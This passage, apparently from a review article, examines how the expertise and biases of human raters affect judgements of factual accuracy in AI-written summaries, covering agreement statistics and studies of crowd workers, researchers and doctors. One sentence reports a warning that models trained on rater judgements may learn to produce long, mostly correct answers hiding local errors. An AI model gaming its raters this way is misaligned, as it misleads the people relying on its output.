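# How the expertise and biases of human raters affect judgements of factual accuracy in machine-generated summaries

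## What it takes to judge whether a summary is accurate

Automatic summarization is the use of computer programs to shorten a text while keeping its main content. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent summaries of news stories, meetings, medical records and research papers, but these summaries still contain errors. To find out how many, researchers ask people to compare each summary with its source text. These raters may be crowd workers hired online for short tasks, doctors judging summaries of clinical notes, or the researchers themselves. Later studies usually use their judgements as the correct answers, so it matters how often raters are wrong and why.

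Judging whether a summary is accurate can look as simple as checking one number against the source. *TRUE* (2022), a study that pooled eleven human-labelled datasets, opens with a news report on the death of Phyllis Schlafly, a prominent American conservative, at the age of 92. The machine-generated summary gives her age as 87. It is otherwise fluent and on topic, so a reader without the source would have no reason to question the age.

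### From claims to a verdict

A rater who checks the Schlafly summary properly first breaks it into claims: that she was American, that she was a conservative activist, that she died, and that she was 87. The rater then finds the words in the source that bear on each claim, works out what they mean, and compares them with the claim. The rater judges the summary as a whole only after making these comparisons. This takes seconds when the source is one sentence, but every step is harder with longer texts.

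Splitting is a problem because sentences carry several claims at once. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LONGEVAL*, worked with summaries of about 200 words and found their sentences so overloaded that they cut them again at conjunctions and punctuation marks. (The size of the unit is one of several features of the rating procedure that can change the result.)

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) say in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* that finding the evidence takes the most time, and they built a tool that highlights likely passages for the rater. The science fiction stories that Krishna and colleagues used average about 5,200 words. An invented claim takes the longest to check, because there is no passage to find and the rater can be sure of that only after searching the whole story.

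After finding the relevant passage in the source, a rater still has to interpret it. In one example from Ding and colleagues, the source says that José Aldo was making the eighth defence of his belt in a title fight against Conor McGregor, but the summary says that McGregor was making it. The relevant words all appear in the source, but the summary applies them to the wrong man. In another example, the source reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986, and the summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. The source does not mention the Masters, so a rater has to know that its winner receives a green jacket to see that the source fully supports the summary.

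Raters need a standard for comparing a summary with its source. Krishna and colleagues count a statement as an error if it contradicts the source, or if the source does not state, heavily imply or logically entail it. Some disagreement between raters comes from borderline cases, where they can dispute whether the source "heavily" implies a statement.

In most datasets, the last step follows a strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people apply this rule. Their four datasets held only one verdict per summary, so they had five language models judge each sentence and combined the scores by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum reproduces the strict rule, because one unsupported sentence brings the summary's score to 0. The mean gives partial credit, so a summary with one unsupported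 sentence out of three scores 0.67. The mean tracked the recorded verdicts better than the minimum for all five models on two datasets, and for three of the five models on the other two.

This evidence is weaker than the main result. The gaps clearly exceed the margins of error only on HaluEval, which Ding and colleagues list as annotated by ChatGPT, not people. A manual check is more persuasive. An annotator reread sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries marked as faithful, and 37 of the 51 from datasets other than HaluEval were real errors. So people do pass summaries that the strict rule would fail, but we can't tell from their verdicts whether they noticed the bad sentence and forgave it or missed it.

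### Faithful, factual and hallucinated

A summary is faithful if the source supports every statement in it, and factual if every statement is true, whether or not the source supports it. *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a report about a woman in custody in Belfast. One version of the summary adds that Belfast is "a city of the United Kingdom", which is factual but not faithful, since the report does not mention it. Another version adds "a city in America", which is neither. A summary can also be faithful but not factual, for example if it repeats a newspaper's misprint of someone's age.

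Research teams differ on whether it is a fault for a summary to add a true statement that isn't in the source. *TRUE* counts only what is in the source, because judging truth in the world depends on what each rater knows and believes. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, accept added background knowledge if it is correct and improves the summary. The Belfast summary with the correct addition would fail under the first policy and pass under the second, even if no rater made a mistake.

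Researchers call content that the source does not support "hallucination" and divide it into two kinds. A recent survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), defines intrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict the source and extrinsic ones as those that add something a reader cannot verify against it. The Aldo and McGregor mix-up is intrinsic. Maynez and colleagues give an extrinsic example, in which a system's summary of an article on the choice of a Conservative candidate for mayor of London calls the contest the "2016" election. The year is correct but does not appear in the article.

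Additions that happened to be true were rare. Maynez and colleagues had raters check the hallucinated summaries against the article, Wikipedia and Google Search, and more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. The systems were small by present standards, so the proportion may not hold today.

The labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have also changed in meaning. Maynez and colleagues called a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses information in the source and extrinsic if it ignores the source. Schlafly's age of 87 is intrinsic under the survey's wording because it contradicts the article, but the older wording suggests it is extrinsic because the number doesn't appear in the article. Counts of each type from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

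### Three kinds of expertise

Papers use the word "expert" for raters with different advantages. One is knowledge of the field, such as a cardiologist's knowledge of heart drugs. The second is training in the rating task, in which the rater studies the definitions, works through examples and has mistakes corrected. The third is close knowledge of the source, from reading it carefully or having written it.

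Field knowledge should help most with interpretation. It lets a rater see that two terms name the same condition, or that a small change of wording reverses a finding. At the next step, though, it can lead a rater to miss errors. The golf follower who reads "six Masters wins" may fill in the missing link from memory and not notice that the source lacks it, and anyone who knows where Belfast is may accept the added phrase without checking. Both are errors under the strict definition of faithfulness, and a rater without that knowledge would have caught them.

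Training in the task should help raters split a summary into claims, compare those claims with the source, and decide whether the summary is accurate. A trained rater knows that a subordinate clause counts as a claim, that a true statement may still be an error if it isn't in the source, and that one inaccurate sentence is enough to fail a summary. Knowledge of the source should help raters find evidence for claims, and especially help them judge claims that have none, because a rater who knows a story well can tell that an event never happens in it.

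In practice, rating teams have a mix of these advantages. Ding and colleagues used two graduate students in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Both had published on trustworthy AI, and they reviewed model examples and passed a quiz before they began. They could look up subjects such as golf or boxing with a search engine. Krishna and colleagues also describe their raters as experts, but chose people with a background in English, creative writing or education for the stories, and people used to analysing biomedical articles for the medical papers. Some of the story ratings they reused came from professional copy editors who had helped to create the dataset and so had already worked with the material.

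A study can vary one kind of expertise while holding another fixed. *MSciNLI* (2024) did this for a related task, in which people judge how two sentences from scientific papers relate to each other. Its expert and non-expert raters received the same training and pay, and differed only in whether they had a background in the relevant scientific fields. This makes any difference in their scores much easier to attribute to field knowledge. When specialists get careful instruction and crowd workers get a short web form, a comparison cannot separate the effect of field knowledge from the effect of instruction.

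Readers often lack the information to tell which situation they are in. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks of all kinds in 1,603 language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers frequently reported the raters' expertise but often left out their training, and the gaps were worst in studies that evaluate models. A language model extracted these details, and it matched a hand-checked set about as well as human readers matched each other.

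### Misses, false alarms and balanced accuracy

A rater can miss a real error or raise a false alarm by marking a correct statement as wrong. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the rater catches, and specificity is the share of correct statements that the rater accepts.

Plain accuracy, the percentage of right verdicts, hides the difference when errors are scarce. Suppose that 10 of 100 summaries contain an error. A rater who passes everything without reading is right 90 times. A careful rater who catches 7 of the 10 errors, and wrongly rejects 9 of the 90 good summaries, is right only 88 times. Balanced accuracy corrects for this. As *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (2024) defines it for errors in meeting summaries, it is the average of sensitivity and specificity:

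balanced accuracy = ½ × (errors caught ÷ all errors + correct items passed ÷ all correct items)

The first rater now scores 50%, the average of 0% and 100%. The second scores 80%, the average of 70% and 90%. *SummaC* (2021), a collection of six datasets for testing automatic checkers, adopted this measure because the share of one label ranged from 6% to 91% across the datasets, so plain accuracy would have meant something different in each.

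Ding and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, a language model, as a checker. It found 21.3% of the unfaithful sentences and raised hardly any false alarms. Because faithful sentences outnumbered unfaithful ones by about five to one, its plain accuracy works out at more than 85%. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on faithful and unfaithful sentences, was 60.4%. The best checker in the test, GPT-5 with access to web pages that the raters had saved, reached a balanced accuracy of 83.6%.

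All these figures can be calculated only if somebody already knows which summaries contain errors. That is usually what human raters are asked to determine, so researchers check whether the raters agree instead.

### What agreement statistics measure

Take two raters who each judge the same 100 summaries.

| | B passes | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 85 | 6 | 91 |
| **A rejects** | 6 | 3 | 9 |
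| **Total** | 91 | 9 | 100 |

They give the same verdict on 88 summaries, so their raw agreement is 88%. But each of them passes 91% of what they see, and two people who did that at random would often coincide. Both would pass a given summary with probability 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.828, and both would reject it with probability 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.008. Chance alone therefore yields agreement of about 0.836. Cohen's kappa, the most familiar agreement statistic, is the share of the remaining room that the raters actually filled:

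κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.836) ÷ (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.27

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is low here because at least one rater rejected 15 summaries, but both rejected only 3 of them. If the raters had both passed 44 summaries, both rejected 44 and still disagreed on 12, raw agreement would still be 88%, but kappa would be 0.76.

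*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) points out that if one label covers 95% of items, chance agreement is 90.5%, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) describes a search for rare gene-renaming phrases, which made up about 200 words of a 19,000-word text. Two people who marked entirely different sets of 200 words would still agree on 98% of the text.

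Other statistics estimate chance agreement differently. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement and works with any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing. For the table above, it also comes to about 0.27. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement in a way that is less sensitive to lopsided labels, and gives about 0.86 for the same verdicts. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains that AC1's inventor meant it for the "kappa paradox", in which kappa is low although raters agree on nearly everything. Kappa is more useful here for judging whether the raters pick out the same bad summaries, since AC1 stays close to raw agreement. Verbal grades such as "fair" and "substantial" add little, and James notes that their thresholds are not universally accepted. Artstein reports that computational linguists have mostly settled on 0.8 as the threshold for reliable labels.

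Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose that 9 of the 100 summaries contain a wrong number and another 11 credit an action to the wrong person. Two raters who both check numbers and skim the rest will reject the same 9 and pass the same 91. Their kappa is 1, but each has missed 11 of the 20 inaccurate summaries, for a balanced accuracy of 72.5%. Artstein and Poesio note that two witnesses to the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Agreement shows that a procedure gives repeatable results, which is necessary but not sufficient for correct labels.

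Experts can still miss errors after discussing summaries together. In *STORYSUMM* (2024), a study of story summaries, three of the researchers agreed on joint labels. They found 19 unfaithful summaries that the original annotators had judged faithful, but missed 11 that those annotators had caught.

### How researchers use the verdicts

Maynez and colleagues used one set of judgements for all three common purposes. They trained raters fluent in English through two pilot studies. Then, for 500 news articles, they collected three judgements on each summary. The first purpose was to rank four systems. The best produced summaries free of hallucination 26.9% of the time, and the worst 20.7%.

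They then tested automatic measures against the raters. A program that estimates whether one text logically follows from another correlated with the raters' faithfulness verdicts at 0.43. The usual measure of the time, which counts words shared with a human-written summary, correlated at 0.20. This kind of test treats the human verdicts as correct, so a program that flags a mistake the raters missed is marked as raising a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues add that if raters forgive one bad sentence among several good ones, the top-scoring program may be the one whose ratings are lenient in the same way.

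Third, Maynez and colleagues used the raters' verdicts to train the program further. They then had it choose the best of the four systems' summaries for each article, which raised the faithful share to 31.7%. The program had already reached 31.5% without this training, so the verdicts contributed little of the gain. Models that write the text are now also trained on human judgements, and Zhang and colleagues warn that these models may learn to produce long, mostly correct answers with local errors if raters reward such answers.

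## The same summaries judged by crowd workers, trained raters and researchers

Since 2010, researchers have given the same summaries to several groups of raters to test whether their verdicts differ. The summaries were mostly of news articles and short stories. The "experts" in these studies are usually summarization researchers, who know the task well but have no special knowledge of the subjects of the texts.

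### News summaries

Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, asked whether crowd workers could replace the expert judges of the Text Analysis Conference, which compares summarization systems from different teams. In 2009, each system wrote a 100-word summary of ten news articles on each of 44 topics. The conference's judges scored the summaries from 1 to 10 for overall quality and for linguistic quality. Gillick and Liu had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks, score summaries from eight of the systems on the same scales. Two workers scored each summary, and workers were paid $0.07 for each summary they scored.

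The workers and experts disagreed most about a simple program that copies the opening sentences of the most recent article, up to 100 words. The experts ranked it sixth of eight for overall quality, while the workers ranked it first. Both groups gave it their highest score for linguistic quality, which makes sense because a journalist wrote those sentences in that order. Gillick and Liu suggest that readability matters more to amateur judges, or is easier for them to recognize. The workers' average scores put the other seven systems in the same order as the experts' did, except for one neighbouring pair that was swapped, though few of the differences were statistically significant.

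None of these scores measures factual accuracy. Overall quality combines content with readability, and the workers saw two expert-written reference summaries instead of the articles, so they could not have checked the content against the source. The study shows that lay raters reward good prose, but not whether they would have noticed a false statement.

The workers' scores were also noisy. Two workers who scored the same summary differed by an average of 2.4 points on overall quality. Differences between workers accounted for 44% of the variation in scores, and differences between systems for only 5%. For the experts, the figures were 28% and 13%. Gillick and Liu rejected nearly 30% of the submissions because the worker had finished in under 25 seconds, typically by giving the same score throughout. When they raised the pay to $0.10, they had to reject more work. The experts were somewhat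 inconsistent too. In the 226 cases where an expert unknowingly scored two identical summaries, both got the same overall score only 53% of the time.

Crowd workers' judgements came much closer to researchers' when Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, asked them about accuracy alone. The workers saw the whole article beside the summary and marked each summary sentence as correct, incorrect or unclear. The screen highlighted the article sentence that shared the most words with the summary sentence. Falke and colleagues collected 14 crowd labels for each of 140 sentences, from 50 summaries, and had two annotators from their laboratory label the same sentences. They merged the crowd labels with a statistical model that gives more weight to reliable workers. The merged labels agreed substantially with the laboratory's when three workers labelled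 each sentence, and agreement levelled off at a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 with nine.

That is a good result for a group of nine, but a typical worker might not do as well alone. The task was also fairly easy, since many of the summary sentences copied their wording from the article. In a separate test, Falke and colleagues used 373 pairs of summary sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and showed each pair with its source sentence. Crowd workers chose the incorrect one 16.1% of the time, even though they didn't have to search an article. A review, *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024), reports a higher kappa of 0.86 between the majority of three Mechanical Turk workers and one expert, but on only 20 summaries.

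A much larger comparison gave the opposite result. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected eight ratings for each of the summaries that 16 systems produced of 100 news articles, five from Mechanical Turk workers and three from experts. The workers earned about $12 an hour and had long records of approved tasks. The experts had written about summarization, two of them for academic conferences and one in an undergraduate thesis. Both groups followed the same instructions and scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency (the study's term for faithfulness).

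At first, the experts agreed with each other less than the workers did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.49. The experts then reviewed the scores on which they differed by more than 2 points, and their alpha rose to 0.71. In this round they could see each other's scores, and the researchers encouraged them to stay critical and to discuss contested cases where necessary. Some of the rise is automatic, because they revised the scores that had kept alpha low. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could pull scores towards the group average. The higher alpha therefore doesn't show that three experts working alone would reach the same judgement.

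The two groups' average scores had a correlation close to 0. Three summaries of a story about a Queen's guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace illustrate this.

| Summary | Consistency: experts | Consistency: workers | Fluency: experts | Fluency: workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Inaccurate but fluent | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Accurate but repetitive | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

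The workers gave the inaccurate summary a higher score for consistency than the accurate but repetitive one. Their scores also barely differed across the four scales. Fabbri and colleagues think the workers may have formed one overall impression of each summary and let it influence all four scores.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (*Rating Roulette*, 2025) reanalysed the same ratings one scale at a time. Agreement among the experts reached an alpha of 0.80 on consistency, while agreement among the workers was between 0.48 and 0.51 on every scale. Agreement between experts and workers never exceeded 0.25 and was highest on relevance, not consistency.

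The near-zero correlation probably exaggerates how much the workers and experts differed on accuracy. The experts gave 12 of the systems an average above 4.8 out of 5 for consistency, so their scores for most summaries varied little, which left little for the workers to match. The comparison also treats the three experts' scores as correct without an independent check, and other researchers have since corrected some of them.

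In *Evaluation of Summarization Systems across Gender, Age, and Race*, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2021) argue that disagreement among lay raters reflects social differences, which an evaluation should represent. They reject the view, which they attribute to Gillick and Liu, that lay people are unsuitable raters because their opinions diverge. In their experiment, Mechanical Turk workers compared two summaries of a Wikipedia biography, one from a program published in 2004 and one from a program published in 2020. Most groups preferred the newer program, but women under 30 preferred the older one by 48% to 45%, as did Black raters under 30 by 49% to 43%.

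This study measured preferences and collected ratings of fluency, informativeness and usefulness, but it had no expert group and did not ask about accuracy. Both programs copy whole sentences from the source, so their summaries would have contained few false statements. The study's argument applies well to *SummEval*'s relevance scores, since readers can want different things from a summary. The argument is much weaker for consistency, because a rater who overlooks a wrong name has made a mistake, whatever their background.

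### Short stories

*STORYSUMM* reports the widest gap between groups. It uses 32 stories that amateur writers posted on Reddit, with three summaries of each by different language models. The stories average 767 words, short enough for raters to read in full. They are also obscure, so the models are unlikely to have seen summaries of them in training.

Before choosing their raters, the researchers compared four people from Mechanical Turk with four from Upwork, a site where clients hire freelancers. Each person gave each summary a single verdict, and a summary counted as faithful if at least three of the four judged it faithful. The Mechanical Turk group rated 97% of the summaries faithful, and the Upwork group 64%. The researchers did the same task themselves and judged 45% faithful.

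These percentages appear to cover only 33 of the 96 summaries, all written by older models. According to the appendix, the Upwork test used those 33, and the researchers judged 45% of them faithful, compared with 55% of the full set. Of the 33, the Mechanical Turk group judged 32 faithful, the Upwork group 21 and the researchers 15. Only 8 are faithful according to the study's final labels. The Mechanical Turk group flagged one summary, so it missed at least 24 of the 25 unfaithful ones. The Upwork group flagged 12, all of them unfaithful.

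The researchers dropped Mechanical Turk and labelled all 96 summaries in three ways. In one, three Upwork raters, who had passed a short test and were paid $100 each, went through each summary sentence by sentence and explained every error they marked. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them marked the same sentence. In the expert procedure, three of the researchers judged whole summaries and then discussed their disagreements until they settled on one verdict, which took about ten hours in total. Before the discussion, all three had agreed on only 46% of the summaries, compared with the 25% expected if each had tossed a coin.

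In the last procedure, GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, listed possible errors in each summary. Three new Upwork raters read the list before giving their verdicts and had to say in writing whether they agreed with each suggestion. GPT-4 was prompted to find a possible inconsistency even if the summary had none, so many of its suggestions were wrong.

The researchers then merged the results, accepting all 54 summaries that either the sentence-by-sentence raters or the experts had flagged. They checked the flags from the AI-assisted procedure by hand, discarded the mistaken ones and added 6 more summaries, for a total of 60. The counts below are calculated from the percentages the study reports.

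| Procedure | Summaries flagged | Caught, of 60 unfaithful | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork raters, sentence by sentence | 35 | 35 | 0 by definition |
| Researchers, after discussion | 43 | 43 | 0 by definition |
| Upwork raters with GPT-4's suggestions | 65 | 50 | 15 |

The raters who judged summaries sentence by sentence agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.85, which would usually count as a sign of reliable labels. They still missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries, while the researchers missed 17.

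Many of the missed errors were small. In one story a man turns a woman down and his husband then calls her a "Karen", but the summary attributes both actions to the same man. Only the AI-assisted raters caught this. Only the researchers noticed that another summary had named a dog Tomorrow, when the dog had misunderstood someone saying "I'll see you tomorrow." The errors that raters caught under every procedure tended to concern the main events of the story.

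AI assistance also misled raters. In a story about a family curse, GPT-4's feedback marked a summary's description of a girl named Hope as a victim of the curse as an error, on the grounds that the real target was her father. The raters accepted this, although Hope says in the story that she has been cursed. Results also depended on the kind of help. On the set of 33 summaries, the researchers also gave four Upwork raters a critique of each summary by Anthropic's Claude. These raters caught only 9 of the 25 unfaithful summaries and rejected 3 of the 8 faithful ones, which was worse than the four raters who had no help. With GPT-4's list of suggestions, raters caught 21 of the 25 and rejected one faithful summary.

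### Estimating the errors that nobody found

If three procedures each found errors that the others missed, all three may have missed some errors too. The overlap between the errors found by two groups gives a rough estimate of how many. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If half of the next catch is marked, they probably marked about half the fish in the lake.

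In *STORYSUMM*, the sentence-by-sentence raters flagged 35 summaries and the researchers flagged 43, and 24 of these were the same. The raters had therefore caught 24 of the researchers' 43, or 56%. If they also caught 56% of all the unfaithful summaries, the total is:

total ≈ (35 × 43) ÷ 24 ≈ 63

The two groups found 54 between them, leaving about 9 that neither found. The AI-assisted procedure found 6 of these, bringing the merged total to 60.

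The two totals are close, but 63 is probably too low. The method assumes that a group is equally likely to catch any unfaithful summary, but some errors are much easier to see than others. Suppose 50 of 100 unfaithful summaries contain an obvious error that both groups always catch, and the other 50 contain a subtle error that each group catches one time in five. Each group then flags 60 summaries. They share the 50 obvious ones and, on average, 2 of the subtle ones, so the estimate is 60 × 60 ÷ 52, or about 69. It falls short of 100 because the shared easy errors make both groups look more thorough than they are.

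The same thing must have happened to some extent with the stories, since all three procedures caught the same 20 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. False alarms would push the estimate the other way, because wrongly flagging a faithful summary raises one group's count but usually not the overlap. The researchers filtered the flags from the AI-assisted procedure but not those from the first two, so a few mistakes could remain. Still, the merged total of 60 unfaithful summaries is best read as a minimum, since some of the 36 labelled faithful may contain errors that nobody has found.

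### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Crowd workers can also mark errors that aren't there. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 workers from Prolific, a recruitment site for research participants, checked short highlights against the longer descriptions they came from. They marked problems in 42% of the highlights. Specialists from the researchers' own organization then reviewed 20 marked passages for each of three error types and found no error in slightly more than half.

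The researchers suspect the length of the descriptions was to blame. When workers couldn't quickly find a piece of information in the source, they marked it as an error. The Mechanical Turk workers in *STORYSUMM* may have been just as unwilling to search, but they judged nearly everything accurate. Hurried raters can therefore make a system look better or worse than it is, depending on what they do when they are unsure. The specialists only rechecked passages that workers had marked, so the study doesn't show how many errors the workers missed.

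In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) found that raters with relevant training missed most errors. They studied chatbot answers to medical questions, not summaries, so the raters judged whether statements were true of the world. The initial raters were medical professionals, students training for medical professions, and AI researchers. When these raters disagreed with each other, or with a language model also looking for errors, Cecil and Freedman sent the passage to further reviewers, who were either medical experts or fact-checkers.

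In all three groups, a single initial rater caught few of the confirmed errors, including only 21% of those that the medical reviewers confirmed and 20% of those that the fact-checkers confirmed. Some of the missed errors were major, since the medical reviewers identified a major error in their initial judgements only 35% of the time.

These figures depend heavily on the reviewers, though. When two medical reviewers saw the same passage, they agreed 81% of the time, but nearly all of that agreement was on passages they both thought wrong, and alpha was only 0.05. Reviewers also read comments describing the suspected error, which may have persuaded them. Some of the errors they confirmed were wrong citations or missing information, which the initial raters had not been told to look for. On the other hand, reviewers saw only 35 passages that both the raters and the language model had passed,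 all from answers in which the researchers had tried to plant an error. Other unnoticed errors never reached a reviewer, so the true catch rate could be even lower.

### Whether expertise explains the gap

*STORYSUMM* does not isolate the effect of expertise, because the researchers differed from the crowd workers in other ways too. The researchers cared about the results and describe themselves as motivated to produce thoughtful labels. They could also take as long as they liked and talk to each other.

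Discussion alone could account for much of the researchers' lead over the Upwork group on the 33 summaries. Suppose every reader has a 40% chance of noticing the error in an unfaithful summary. If three readers confer, and any one who notices the error can convince the others by pointing to the passage, they will catch it unless all three miss it. Their chance of catching it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Four readers who vote without conferring need at least two people to notice the error, which has a 52% chance of happening. The actual rates were 72% for the researchers and 48% for the Upwork group. A gap of this size can therefore arise without any difference in skill, though this doesn't prove that the two groups were equally skilled, since real discussions don't always go to the person who is right.

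The voting rule can't explain why the Mechanical Turk group did so badly, because the Upwork group answered the same question under the same rule. Neither group consisted of experts, but they disagreed on at least 11 of the 33 summaries. The Upwork group and the researchers differed by only 6 in the total number of summaries they passed. Attention, pay and reading ability are possible reasons for the gap between the two crowd groups, and the study cites evidence that the quality of responses on Mechanical Turk has fallen sharply in the past decade. Crowd workers therefore vary widely in performance. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), for example, only 167 of 787 Prolific candidates passed a test based on 20 examples that experts had already rated.

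*SummEval* offers a fairer test in one respect, because it gave experts and workers the same instructions and had the experts work alone at first. Working alone, the experts agreed with each other no more than the workers did. They may still have found more of the real errors, since raters can agree and be wrong. None of these comparisons could settle the question, because none gave researchers and well-screened crowd workers the same pay, time and chance to confer and also scored both groups against labels that neither had produced.

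## Doctors and other specialists as judges in their own field

Researchers who build systems to summarize patient records or medical papers usually ask doctors to check the results. These doctors often know the subject but not the rating task, unlike the experts in the news and story studies, who knew the task but not the subjects. The medical studies show what doctors notice and how often they disagree, but they provide very little evidence of how many more errors a doctor catches than a careful lay reader would.

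### What knowledge of the field adds

In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) asked ten headache specialists to judge short summaries of the research on ten clinical questions. The specialists, who averaged 21.9 years of medical experience, each wrote one summary of 200 to 300 words. Three language models (Anthropic's Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1) wrote summaries on the same questions, using abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers. Each specialist then assessed all four summaries for five questions other than their own, without knowing the source of each, and took off a point for every flaw. This produced 200 assessments, five per summary.

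The specialists' comments show where their knowledge mattered. One noticed that a summary said "midbrain" where the cited paper said "mesencephalon". A rater who didn't know that these are the same part of the brain might mark a correct statement as an error. Other specialists objected to drug doses used in trials but not in medical practice, or wanted summaries to avoid repeating a mistake in a source. A summary with either problem may still be faithful to its source, but these specialists were also judging whether it was true and useful to a doctor, which a lay rater could not easily do.

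*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) provides a second example. Seven general practitioners (GPs) invented 70 patient records, and a GP and GPT-4 each summarized every record in about 100 words. According to one of GPT-4's summaries, a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the condition was getting worse. The GP who rated the summary checked the record and found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the starting dose. Nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether the diabetes was worse. The invented reason is medically plausible, so a doctor who skimmed the summary could easily have accepted it.

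### Detection by seniority

Such examples can't show how often field knowledge helps. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because it compares radiologists at three levels of seniority. The texts were radiology reports, not summaries, but each describes the findings of a scan and then gives a short "impression" based on them, so catching an error often means comparing a short text with a longer one. In one example, the findings describe a bone fragment in the left little finger, but the impression places it in the right.

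Shen and colleagues planted 64 errors in 50 reports and mixed those reports with 50 correct ones. Twelve radiologists in two groups of six read all 100 reports. The table shows the share of errors each radiologist caught. Residents are doctors still training in the specialty, and attending radiologists have finished.

| Level | First group | Second group | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 73%, 72% | 94%, 84% | 81% |
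| Attending radiologists | 69%, 66% | 70%, 69% | 68% |
| Residents | 41%, 36% | 53%, 52% | 45% |

Residents caught far fewer errors but did not raise more false alarms. They wrongly flagged something in 2% to 5% of reports, compared with 2% to 8% for the others. The second group worked under conditions meant to match those of a language model that had seen six worked examples. Its higher scores could come from those conditions or from differences between the people in the groups.

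Medical knowledge explains only part of the difference between senior radiologists and residents. Noticing that an impression leaves out an important finding takes medical judgement, and seniors caught 75% of these omissions while residents caught 44%. But the difference was even larger for a mixed group of errors that included wrong dates, units and punctuation, where seniors caught 77% and residents 23%. A reader without medical training can see that a lesion measures 1.2 cm in the findings and 1.2 mm in the impression. Senior radiologists often proofread other doctors' reports as part of their job, so they also have more practice at proofreading.

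Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Shen and colleagues ran a smaller test on 100 reports, half of which had failed quality control, from two other hospitals. One attending radiologist caught 72% of the 60 errors and one resident caught 62%. This gap is much narrower, but the test included only one person at each level.

### Cardiac surgeons and the wrong dates

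Field knowledge helps little when a rater checks a summary against a text that is itself wrong. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a system that summarizes the hospital stays of heart bypass patients. Fifteen cardiac surgeons rated its summaries of the same ten cases from 1 to 5, which gave 150 ratings on each scale. They saw each summary beside a hospital doctor's note on the same stay and knew which text was machine-generated.

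The average score for correctness was 3.56. The surgeons gave 17 scores of 1 and 18 scores of 2, and 26 of these 35 low scores were for cases "initially interpreted" as having errors in the postoperative day, the number of days since the operation. Gao and colleagues checked the days against the timeline in each patient's record. They found no wrong days in the ten machine-generated summaries but found some in four of the ten doctors' notes.

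Most of these 26 low scores were therefore probably false alarms. The surgeons seem to have spotted a real mismatch between the two texts but blamed the wrong one. The label on the machine-generated text may have encouraged this. Without these 26 scores, the average correctness score rises to 4.0.

The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. The system's developers did the checking, and some of the surgeons may have had other reasons for a low score. A wider automated check flagged possible date inconsistencies in 288 of 4,538 doctors' notes (6.35%). Gao and colleagues consider this a lower bound. It is still well below four in ten, so the small sample may have contained unusually many faulty notes.

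Some of the other low scores were for real losses of detail. In one example, the doctor's note had "IV amio and lopressor" and the summary had only "amiodarone". Gao and colleagues describe this as standardizing the wording, but Lopressor is a brand of metoprolol, a different heart drug, so the summary had left out a medicine. A surgeon would know this, but a lay reader might think both words meant the same drug.

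The headache specialists may also have wrongly marked each other's statements as errors. The summaries written by specialists lost an average of 0.86 points for correctness. Misinterpreting the literature accounted for 0.18 points, so under the scoring rules the other 0.68 must have been for invented content or citations. Sonnet's summaries lost 0.30 points for such inventions. Either the specialists wrote things that their references did not support, or their colleagues marked correct statements as invented. Lozano and colleagues do not describe a further check that could settle this.

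Raters are more likely to avoid such mistakes if they know the original source. For *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions* (2026), Camathias, Papp and colleagues recorded a surgeon's first consultations with 20 young patients who had knee problems. The surgeon summarized each consultation, and ChatGPT-4o summarized an automatic transcript of it. Three orthopaedic specialists listened to each recording before they rated the two summaries from 1 to 6, without knowing who had written them.

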